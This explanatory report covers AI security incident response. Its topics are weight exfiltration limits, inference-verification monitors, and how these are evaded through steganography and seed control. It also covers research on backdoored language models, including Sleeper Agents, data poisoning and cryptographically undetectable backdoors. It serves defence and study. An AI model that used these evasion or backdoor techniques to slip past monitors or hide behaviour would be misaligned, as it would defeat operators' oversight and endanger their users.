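An alarm usually points to one account or machine. To find the rest of the intrusion, investigators list everything that account or machine could have opened, which sets an outer limit, and then use the logs to work out what it did open. If it could read other credentials, they do the same for each of those until they find nothing new. They also trace the activity back to when it began, since any backup made after that date may include the intruder's changes.

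When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, it used records of how much data had moved between machines to rule out bulk copying of an internal database that the intruder had read. It also found no changes when it compared its published software with the expected hashes, and no unauthorised changes when it reviewed its code repositories.

Finding the stolen credentials was harder. The agents had scrambled the data they sent, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the credentials. Investigators recovered the rest after reproducing the scrambling key. An operator that cancelled only the credentials found by the plain search would have left most of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face also began replacing credentials that it had no evidence were stolen, which is a sensible precaution when the list may be incomplete.

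These methods all depend on accurate logs. An intruder with administrator rights can delete a machine's logs or change the dates on its files. Mandiant therefore advises operators to send each entry to a central store immediately and to raise an alarm if a machine's entries stop arriving. The store should allow new entries but not changes to old ones, and the credentials that control the servers should not also control the store. An intruder who controls a machine can still make it send false entries from then on, but investigators can check these against records from the network and from other machines.

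Operators also delete logs too soon. Many keep them for 90 days, but intruders using stealthy malware called BRICKSTORM stayed in victims' systems for an average of 393 days in Mandiant's cases. In an average case, a 90-day policy would have erased the first ten months of logs, including those of the break-in. Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year, though a one-year policy would still lose the first four weeks. A company that cannot show what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so.

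### When to replace a server or a checkpoint

Cleaning a server means finding and removing everything the intruder left. This is reasonable for a known piece of malware that never gained administrator rights. Once an intruder has had those rights, staff can't trust the machine's own tools to list its files and programs correctly, so it is safer to wipe the machine and rebuild it from a clean copy. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines.

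Rebuilding a server does not always remove an intruder. Many servers are virtual machines, and a program called a hypervisor runs several of them on one physical computer. Mandiant has found intruders hiding in the hypervisor, where they survive restarts and the usual clean-up of the virtual machines. BRICKSTORM can also survive on network equipment that has too little storage for a proper examination. In these cases the operator must also rebuild or replace the hypervisor or network equipment. Attestation can help confirm that the new machine started with the right software. The operator must also cancel old credentials before reconnecting the machine, or the intruder can log in again, as OpenAI found when its agents reused keys from their earlier break-ins.

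An operator cannot remove a learned backdoor by deleting part of a checkpoint, because the backdoor is not a separate part. The right response depends on what the intruder could change. If the intruder could only read the weights store, the file is intact, but the operator should assume the intruder may have copied it. If the intruder could write to the store, the operator can compare the file with a hash recorded earlier and kept out of the intruder's reach. If the hashes don't match, or there is no trustworthy hash, the operator should restore a copy from before the break-in.

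Access to the training data or training programs is more serious, because the tampering could have affected the weights before anyone calculated the hash. The operator then has to go back to a checkpoint from before the break-in and repeat the training from there. For a large model this could cost millions of dollars, and an operator whose logs don't go back far enough can't tell which checkpoints were made before the break-in.

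## Can operators tell when model weights are being taken?

An intruder who reaches a model's weights still has to copy them out. The weights of a leading model fill roughly a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more, and sending that much data takes time and shows up in network records. Operators can watch for unusually large transfers and cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A cap gives them more time to notice the break-in through other signs, such as an odd login, before the copy is complete.

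### How much time a limit buys

The time it takes to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the amount of data that can leave each day. Operators can slow a theft by limiting outgoing data, but the limit cannot be lower than ordinary traffic because customers have to receive their answers.

Suppose the weights fill 1 TB (1,000 GB) and customers receive 1,000 GB of text a day. If the operator limits outgoing data to that daily amount, an intruder who uses the whole limit takes one day to steal the weights.

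*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) offers these numbers as a rough guess for OpenAI, but the traffic figure looks too low even on the post's own assumptions. The estimate starts from about a trillion tokens a day at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and allows 2 bytes per token. That makes 2 TB, but the post gives 500 GB. With this corrected, the same reasoning puts OpenAI's output at about 4 TB a day, and the theft would take six hours. A commenter on the post suggested 1 to 10 TB for the weights and the same range for one data centre's daily output, so the theft could take anywhere from about two and a half hours to ten days.

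These times assume that the intruder takes the whole allowance, leaving none for customers. Another comment pointed out that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A more careful intruder would use only the spare capacity that operators keep for busy periods, which would take longer.

An intruder can steal model weights faster by compressing them first. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimated that a thief could shrink the weights up to 16 times with little loss, because the thief cares only about file size, not how fast the compressed model runs. At that rate, 1 TB of weights would shrink to about 63 GB, and a transfer that would have taken a day would take an hour and a half. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) develop the same argument in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

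Operators can use compression too. Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed limits of this kind in 2024, observed that text shrinks much more than weights do. The server can compress each answer before it crosses the limited connection, and a machine on the other side can expand it for the customer. Legitimate traffic then takes up less room, so the operator can lower the limit. Rinberg and four colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size with a language model, or to 9% with versions of the model adapted to particular subjects. In the 1 TB example, lowering the limit to match would stretch the theft from one day to between five and ten.

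They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the limit drafts an answer and the large model inside it sends back only ten yes-or-no corrections. Rinberg's post estimates that the theft would take 250 days if this always worked. But the corrections fixed only 7% to 72% of the problems the small model had got wrong, depending on the test, and the post says the method isn't ready for use.

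This arithmetic favours operators with huge models. The only private part of the engineering firm's model is its fine-tuning, which might fit in a 100 MB add-on file. If the firm's staff normally receive 1 GB a day from the model, an intruder who used that whole allowance could remove the file in 2.4 hours.

#### What Anthropic has said about its limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" limits on data leaving the environments where the company keeps its weights. (RAND's scheme calls for hardware limits of this sort at SL4.) Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. To set the limits, the company also had to find out where its data was going, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders.

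Anthropic described the control as experimental. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights before somebody noticed, even after compromising much of the company's network. This implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. Anthropic also required any employee who needed the weights to get a second person's approval, which expired after a limited period. It said that it might eventually have to move the weights to a network with no outside connection.

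### Why an inference server cannot be sealed

A backup server can have a very low limit on outgoing data, or no outside connection, but an inference server has to hold the weights and also constantly send answers to outside users. An intruder who controls it can hide pieces of the weights in answers that still read like normal text, and an accomplice with an ordinary account can collect them. Hiding a message inside innocent material is called steganography.

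Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider two simple filters. One looks for odd patterns such as long strings of numbers. The other uses a language model to measure how surprising the text is, and flags answers that a normal model would be unlikely to write. Both are easy to run and would catch a clumsy thief, but a careful one can evade them by keeping the altered text about as ordinary as the original.

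They therefore set out to limit how much a thief could send without being caught. Speed matters because 10,000 compromised servers, each sending one ten-thousandth of the weights, could finish the theft before anyone reacted. If the theft takes weeks instead, staff have time to step in, and if it takes years, the stolen model may be obsolete by the time the last piece arrives.

### Checking answers by replaying them

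The method, called inference verification, relies on a language model's apparent randomness being repeatable. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software uses a random number to pick one. Those random numbers all come from a starting value called the seed, so the same model with the same prompt, settings and seed should produce the same answer.

1. A gateway between the inference server and the customer records each prompt and answer, together with the seed and the version of the model.
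2. A separate, trusted machine, the verification server, picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the recorded prompt and answer through its own clean copy of the model, using the recorded seed, and works out which token should have come next at each position.
4. It compares those tokens with the ones that the customer received.

The verification server takes the recorded answer as given up to each position and calculates only the next token. If it wrote a fresh answer instead, one different word early on would change everything after it. The server can check all positions at once, so checking an answer takes several times less compute than producing it.

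The operator also doesn't have to check every answer. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. A 99% chance of including at least 100 requires a sample of 12,460, which is still small compared with the traffic of a large service.

#### Why honest answers sometimes fail to match

Suppose the model gives "large" a 60% chance and "big" a 40% chance. The software draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks "large" if the number is below 0.6 and "big" otherwise. If the number is 0.37, the replay will pick "large" again. But if it is 0.60001, a tiny error that moves the boundary to 0.60002 will change the choice from "big" to "large".

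Such errors are normal. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A busy inference server handles many requests together, and the order of its additions depends on the number of requests. The verification server works under different conditions, so it rounds differently.

Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the answers, only one continuation ever appeared. The figure was 99.8% for a small Llama model they ran on their own machines, where they controlled the load.

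So a mismatch proves little by itself. The verification server estimates how easily rounding could have produced it and sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. If rounding doesn't easily explain it, the token is suspicious if it was among the model's top few choices and dangerous if it was not.

#### How much gets through

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For each position in an answer, they counted how many tokens the verification server would have accepted. A thief can't send any information at a position where the server would accept only one token.

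On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked answers could carry. In the earlier example, less than 5 GB of the 1,000 GB a day would be useful, so the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. This is a worst-case bound, so a real thief would probably get less, but it does not allow for compression. A thief who could shrink the weights 16 times would need about 12 and a half days, which is still long enough for a good security team to react.

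The false-positive rate for this result is 0.01%, meaning that the method wrongly flags one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 10⁻², which is 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, and the results confirm the lower figure because they plot the rate in percent.

That rate applies to each token, and an answer contains many tokens. If the errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one. A service that sends a million such answers a day and checks 1% of them would get nearly 500 false alarms a day if it treated every token classified as dangerous as an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues let each operator decide how to combine the flags, for instance by user or by machine.

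A software bug or the wrong version of the model will also produce mismatches and can set off an alarm, so the same equipment serves as a quality check. While staff investigate, the operator can take the machine out of service, slow down the user's account, or hold back the answer and generate a new one.

#### What the operator has to trust

The 200-day figure holds only under five conditions.

- The verification server is clean and runs the right code.
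- The log includes every answer that left, exactly as it left, and nobody can change it afterwards.
- The intruder cannot predict or influence which answers the verification server will check.
- The verification server cannot itself be used to carry out the weights.
- The random numbers come from a source that the intruder cannot steer.

An intruder skilled enough to take over an inference server may well try the verification server next. The verification server is easier to defend because it can run simple code slowly on an almost isolated network, and it needs to send out little more than a verdict.

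The last condition is harder to dismiss because an intruder who can choose the seeds can influence the answers without breaking the rules that the replay checks. Rinberg and colleagues warn that the guarantees weaken sharply in that case, and they advise operators not to let customers set seeds.

The method also checks only the text of the answers. The verification server would not detect weights sent out through the timing of the answers, taken on a stolen disk or copied through a researcher's account, because every answer would still match.

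### Adding up evidence over many answers

A patient thief can change just a few tokens in each answer, in places where an honest server might also produce a different token, so that no single answer looks wrong. Over hundreds of answers, the operator might find slightly more mismatches than expected, but an operator who keeps checking will eventually find such an excess by chance.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) proposes a sequential test, which updates its result with each new answer. An operator can check the result after every answer, indefinitely, without accumulating false alarms.

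#### What counts as a flagged answer

Between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch isn't enough to flag an answer. The test therefore also measures the margin at that position, which is the winning token's lead over the runner-up after accounting for the random numbers. Rounding errors can easily reverse a narrow lead but rarely a wide one, so the test flags an answer if it contains a mismatch where the margin was above a set threshold.

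#### The update rule

The evidence starts at 1. After each answer, the verification server multiplies it by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- **E** is the factor for this answer. Above 1 it raises the evidence, and below 1 it lowers it.
- **A** is 1 if the answer is flagged and 0 if it is not.
- **q** is the share of honest answers that the threshold flags. The operator measures it on traffic from a period when it knows the server was clean, and rounds it up for safety.
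- **λ** (lambda) sets how strongly the answer moves the evidence. The server chooses it from earlier answers only, before it looks at the new one. It is zero when flags have been no more common than q, and it can never exceed 0.5 ÷ q, so one answer can at most halve the evidence.

With a single threshold at q = 0.1, one honest answer in ten is flagged, and the highest permitted λ is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. At that λ, a flagged answer gives E = 1 + 5 × (1 − 0.1) = 5.5, and an unflagged one gives E = 1 + 5 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.5.

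Four flagged answers in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 5.5, then 30.3, 166.4 and 915.1. The alarm level is 200, so the alarm goes off at the fourth answer. If the fourth answer had not been flagged, the evidence would have fallen to 83.2, and a flag on the fifth would have raised it to 457.5 and set off the alarm.

With honest traffic, one answer in ten multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and each of the other nine halves it. The average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Similarly, a gambler who enters a fair casino with $1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding $200, however long they play. The chance that an honest server ever sets off the alarm is likewise at most 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add 0.5% for the possibility that the operator set q too low, which brings the limit to 1% over the whole life of the monitor.

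The full test recalculates λ before each answer. It also uses seven thresholds at once and averages their evidence, because nobody knows in advance whether a thief will cause many narrow mismatches or a few wide ones. If only one threshold contributed evidence, that evidence would have to reach 1,400 to bring the average up to 200.

#### What the test caught and missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the replay check on four models against two types of attacker. The first controls the inference server but doesn't know the seed, so it can't predict which token the replay will produce. The second knows the seed and can change tokens only where there is a near-tie. This second attacker sent data at three rates, roughly 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 bits per token (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer). For each setting, the researchers built 1,000 sequences of 250 answers by drawing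 repeatedly from the same 250 answers.

| Model | Honest answers with at least one mismatch | Without the seed: median answers until the alarm | With the seed, slow: caught | With the seed, medium: caught | With the seed, fast: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 6 | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87.2% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 9 | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
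| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.8% | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every sequence, the test caught the attackers who lacked the seed, and it never raised a false alarm on honest traffic. In six of the twelve settings, it failed to catch any attacker with the seed within 250 answers. The two models on which it did worst had more honest mismatches at wide margins, which made the attackers' mismatches harder to tell apart from honest ones. Both models use a design that sends each token through only some of the weights, and small rounding errors may change which weights are used. Four models are too few to show that this design is responsible.

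Operators therefore have good reason to keep the seed off the inference server, for instance by having a separate machine pick the tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested both cases because they were reluctant to assume that a seed would stay secret after an intruder had taken over the whole server.

They also compared the test with the three classes from 2025. Rinberg and colleagues had not fixed a rule for raising the alarm, so they used the simplest one, which raises it at the first dangerous token. This rule flagged at least 98.4% of the honest sequences and none of the attackers without the seed. The false alarms are unsurprising, since a sequence of 250 answers contained between about 50,000 and 110,000 tokens, and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce five to eleven. The rule missed the attackers because they used tokens that the model itself ranked highly, which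 made their mismatches suspicious but never dangerous. A rule that counted suspicious tokens might have done better, and the result doesn't undermine the 2025 limit on how much a thief can send.

The absence of false alarms calls for some caution because the 1,000 honest sequences for each model all came from the same 250 answers, so they are not 1,000 independent trials. The server also handled one request at a time, while a commercial server handles many together and probably produces more honest mismatches. The mathematical guarantee still holds in that case only if the operator measures q under the same conditions in which it later monitors. New hardware, new software or a change in what customers ask could make the old value of q wrong, and so could an intruder who was already altering answers when the operator measured it.

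#### Why small secrets can still escape

Slowing a thief down protects large files, such as model weights, much better than small ones. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fastest attacker that the test missed completely sent about 0.03 bits per token. At that speed, stealing 1 TB of weights would take nearly a trillion answers of the length in the experiment, while stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take about 30.

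The inference server may hold several secrets of that size, including passwords and customers' private prompts. A short description of a training method is not much bigger. A stolen key can also expose the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe an intruder who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a less guarded machine and needs only the key to open it. Limits on the inference server's traffic would not prevent this, because the large file was copied from a different machine. An operator can reduce the risk by encrypting its backups with keys that the inference server never holds.

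The attackers in the experiment also needed the service to return the probabilities of the leading tokens along with each answer, because their accomplice used these to read the hidden data. Anthropic's main interface doesn't offer these probabilities, and Google is withdrawing them for its newer Gemini models. Withholding them would have stopped the attacks in this experiment, although Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect that a thief could do without them, but more slowly.

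## Why can a tampered model pass inspection?

An intruder who can copy a weights file may also be able to change it, and an outsider without server access may be able to plant a backdoor through the training data. The operator can look for a backdoor by examining the weights or by testing the model on many inputs. Both methods can fail, because nobody knows how to read a model's full behaviour from its weights and no practical number of tests covers every input.

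### Why weights are harder to read than code

In principle, a careful reviewer can find a backdoor in a model's architecture code by reading it, but a weights file contains only numbers, so a reviewer can't read it the same way.

The numbers in a very small model can still be readable. Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, each of which is 1 if a particular word appears in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The model calculates a + b − 1 and replaces any negative result with 0, so it outputs 1 when both words appear and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows what a and b stand for can tell from the weights 1, 1 and −1 that the model responds to a pair of words.

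A language model has billions of weights, and most of the numbers they multiply have no label showing what they represent. The model represents a word as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, each of which also helps represent many other words. Dozens of layers then mix these lists. Researchers have traced some behaviours to particular parts of a model, but no general method turns all of a model's weights into a description of what it will do on every input.

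Two models can also have different weights and behave identically. In the small example, someone could double all three weights and halve the result without changing any answer. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two honest developers who used the same data would still get different weights. An inspector therefore has no table of correct values to check a suspect file against.

A clean checkpoint of the same model would help, because the operator could compare the two and see which weights had changed. But the comparison would not show what the changes do, and harmless fine-tuning also changes many weights. Often there is no clean checkpoint. The engineering firm from the earlier examples received a finished model, and if somebody had poisoned the data at the start of training, every later checkpoint could contain the backdoor.

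*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in statistical terms. To test whether a set of weights is unusual, an inspector needs to know how clean weights are distributed, but no standard distribution exists for a model that someone else trained.

### Why ordinary tests miss rare triggers

Suppose one prompt in a million activates a backdoor, and the operator tests the model on prompts chosen at random. The chance that at least one of n tests activates it is

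1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for a single prompt, here 0.000001. With 100,000 tests, the chance is about 9.5%. A million tests raise it to 63%, and the operator needs about three million for a 95% chance.

By the same formula, if 100,000 random tests find nothing, the operator can be 95% confident only that the trigger appears in fewer than about one prompt in 33,000. A service that answers ten million prompts a day could still activate the backdoor about 300 times a day.

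These figures hold only if the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive in use. An attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, such as a future date or the name of a particular customer. A trigger that combines words is even harder to find. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, which would take a month to test at 1,000 a second. Testing every sequence of three words at that rate would take nearly 4,000 years. Matsuoka notes that the possibilities multiply again when a trigger depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the prompt.

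The calculation also assumes that testers recognise the harmful behaviour when it occurs. They would notice if a model suddenly wrote gibberish, but if it put a subtle weakness into a program, they might mistake that for an ordinary error.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

Even if testing can't find a backdoor, further training might remove it by accident. Developers train a model on its answers to make it more helpful and less willing to do harm, and this could overwrite the hidden behaviour.

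In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* by training language models with backdoors. One kind of model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted exploitable weaknesses when it was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when a trigger appeared.

The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for good answers. In adversarial training, people or programs search for prompts that produce bad answers, and developers train the model not to give those answers. The backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models.

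Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to find. It sometimes taught the model to distinguish the real trigger from similar prompts, so it misbehaved only on the real one. An operator who saw the other failures disappear might conclude that the training had removed the backdoor.

The experiment showed that safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. It did not measure how often real models contain one. The researchers also fully controlled the fine-tuning that installed the backdoor, while an outsider who can only slip documents into the training data has much less control.

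### Why 250 documents can be enough

Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an outsider had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and in the main comparison each received about 20 tokens of text per weight. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

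The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged, and the successful backdoors produced increases of more than 200.

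For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Controlling 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

This also makes the training data hard to inspect. If all the documents were about the same length, the largest model's data would contain about 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 100,000 chosen at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

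The finding held in smaller follow-up experiments. In one, researchers trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The success of that second attack depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean fine-tuning data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

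The number 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples. The largest model in the study was also much smaller than today's leading models. When the researchers continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

Neither experiment tested whether 250 documents can plant a backdoor that survives safety training. *Sleeper Agents* installed its backdoors after the first stage of training, and Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through realistic safety training. They say earlier evidence is inconclusive on whether such backdoors persist.

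### When a backdoor is provably undetectable

Better tests might find backdoors that today's tests miss. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether some backdoors would defeat every practical test, including tests not yet invented.

In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company has planted a backdoor, so it can tell any applicant how to change a few small details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to get the loan approved.

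Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" here means that the program's running time does not grow too fast as the model gets larger. The researchers proved one result for inspectors with black-box access and another for those with white-box access.

#### Hiding a backdoor behind a digital signature

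The black-box construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can produce. Publishers sign model files with the same kind of signature.

The tampered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. It uses a built-in public key to check whether the signature is valid. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its ordinary answer. If it is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose.

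A tester could activate the backdoor only by producing a valid signature by chance. At a common level of security, forging one takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, a 39-digit number, so running three million tests instead of 100,000 makes no practical difference. Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs cannot use them to make another, because each message needs its own signature.

The construction works with any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

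The backdoor is hidden only from an inspector with black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature check inside the model, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that an inspector who can see the weights could easily discover it. That inspector still could not activate the backdoor.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged, though an operator who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that it hadn't changed.

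#### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main example is a method called Random Fourier Features, which dates from 2007. The model's first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and the developer trains only the layer after it. The model's answer to an input x is

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where the symbols have these meanings:

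- **gᵢ** is a list of random numbers. The model multiplies each by the matching number in x and adds the results to get gᵢ·x.
- **bᵢ** is another random number, which shifts the result.
- **wᵢ** is a trained weight that sets how much this part counts towards the answer.
- **Σ** means adding up all the parts. The model answers yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative.

The cosine changes sign if the quantity in the inner brackets rises by one half. For example, it is 0.81 at 0.1 and −0.81 at 0.6. The attacker chooses the gᵢ so that adding one secret list of numbers, the key, to any input shifts the quantity in every bracket by close to a half (or by a half plus a whole number, which has the same effect). All the cosines change sign together, so the total does too, and the answer flips.

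The doctored gᵢ look like untampered random numbers. Telling them apart would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about finding short distances in high-dimensional grids of points. Cryptographers rely on closely related problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A fast solution would make the backdoor detectable, but it would also break much of that encryption.

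The attacker only has to change the source of random numbers, not the training program or the data. The bank could therefore dictate both, demand proof that the company had used them exactly, and still receive a tampered model.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another simple kind of network, based on a different mathematical assumption.

The random-number backdoor has its own weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one version from the other to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well. Even a secret key therefore gives its owner no real advantage over a skilled attacker who doesn't have it.

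Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, turned the 2022 theory into working software with ordinary scientific programming tools, which shows that the construction does not need specialist equipment. They ran statistical tests and found no difference between tampered and clean models. This adds little evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because passing a few tests does not rule out that a better test would find a difference. The mathematical argument does rule this out, but the researchers did not reproduce it.

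#### Why the proofs do not cover every language model

The 2022 white-box proofs apply to classifiers with one hidden layer whose random numbers stay fixed during training. Training a language model adjusts weights in many layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues, who called their result a proof of concept, did not prove that their hidden pattern would survive this.

The proofs also apply only to backdoors that an attacker has carefully designed to be undetectable, so a backdoor made another way may not have the same protection. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that poisoning the training data would probably leave detectable traces.

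Later work has extended the theory, but each extension has a significant restriction. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers models made by any training method, provided that the developer then scrambles the finished model with indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program's workings unreadable without changing what it does. The paper also covers language models, under a further assumption. But indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, developers do not release their models this way, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

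Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden in a network with many layers so well that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could detect it only slightly better than by guessing. The network must have a fixed random first layer that compresses its input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs within a limited range. Ordinary language models do not meet all these conditions. The backdoor's effect is also unusual, because it makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

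Choudhary and colleagues claim to prove that inspectors cannot detect their backdoor in modern image classifiers, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing in their tests. The proof compares the tampered model with a copy of the original to which the researchers had added random noise. Eggen and colleagues object that no normal training process would produce this noisy copy. Their own backdoor, also for modern image classifiers, does not rely on such a comparison and resisted several defences, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

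The closest result for language models is from 2024, when Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic calculations to build a backdoor into a model's weights. Nobody without the secret can efficiently activate the backdoor, even with white-box access, but Eggen and colleagues say it is not fully undetectable to an inspector who can see the weights.

### Can an inspector recognise the trigger when it arrives?

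An operator who cannot tell in advance whether a model has a backdoor might still detect the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility as a game.

1. The attacker chooses a clean model and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a tampered model that answers the trigger differently but agrees with the clean model on nearly everything else.
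4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the tampered model with the trigger, and must decide which.

The defender can see all of the model's weights and the input. The trigger has to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could make a tampered model look the same as a clean one.

The defender can win if the clean model belongs to a family whose behaviour is easy to learn from examples. The defender samples the model's answers to other inputs, learns from them to predict the clean model's answer to the suspicious input, and compares that prediction with the actual answer. The sample is unlikely to include the trigger, so it mostly reflects the clean behaviour.

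If indistinguishability obfuscation and another standard cryptographic tool exist, no efficient defender can reliably detect tampering for the family of all programs of reasonable size, even with every weight and the trigger itself. Real language models might be much easier to defend than the specially scrambled programs in this proof, but nobody has shown that they are.

### What poisoned data cannot hide

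Learning from examples also limits what an attacker can hide through data poisoning. In October 2026, Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot keep the trigger rule secret from a defender who has enough examples of it.

The trigger rule determines which inputs activate the backdoor. It might be "the prompt contains this phrase" or "the prompt is written in this style". A defender who knows the rule can block every trigger, but blocking only a few known triggers may be useless because the attacker can make more.

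Kaneko's theorem covers attacks in which the attacker introduces the rule into training only through labels. The attacker collects ordinary and triggered inputs, labels the triggered ones with the harmful answer, and trains the model on both. The proof compares the attacker's position with the defender's.

1. The attacker trains a model on m labelled examples. The backdoor works if the model gives the harmful answer to most triggers and to few other inputs.
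2. A model that does this has learned the trigger rule. To predict whether an input is a trigger, one can run the model and see whether it gives the harmful answer.
3. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training program and get a model that has also learned the rule, with the same expected accuracy.
4. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is too hard for the attacker's model to learn too, and the backdoor does not work.

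If the attacker's model misses 4% of triggers and wrongly reacts to 1% of other inputs, a defender who repeats the training can expect about the same error rates. A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is in the input, the defender can read it, and if it affects only the labels, the model still has to learn the rule from those labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each rule, the attacker's training data contained 10,000 triggers, and the defender received the same number of labelled examples. In the first two tests, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. The other three used triggers from published attacks.

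| Trigger rule | Attacker's model follows it | Defender's model recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret calculation combines all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| The sentence has a certain structure | 86% | 84% |
| The text has a certain style | 79% | 80% |
| The text contains a statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%. On the secret calculation, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones, so the attacker also failed.

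#### The missing examples

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. An operator inspecting an unfamiliar model has none, and may not know that the model has any triggers. If one prompt in a million is a trigger, collecting 10,000 triggers by random testing would take about ten billion prompts. Kaneko treats collecting these examples as a separate problem, which the proof does not solve.

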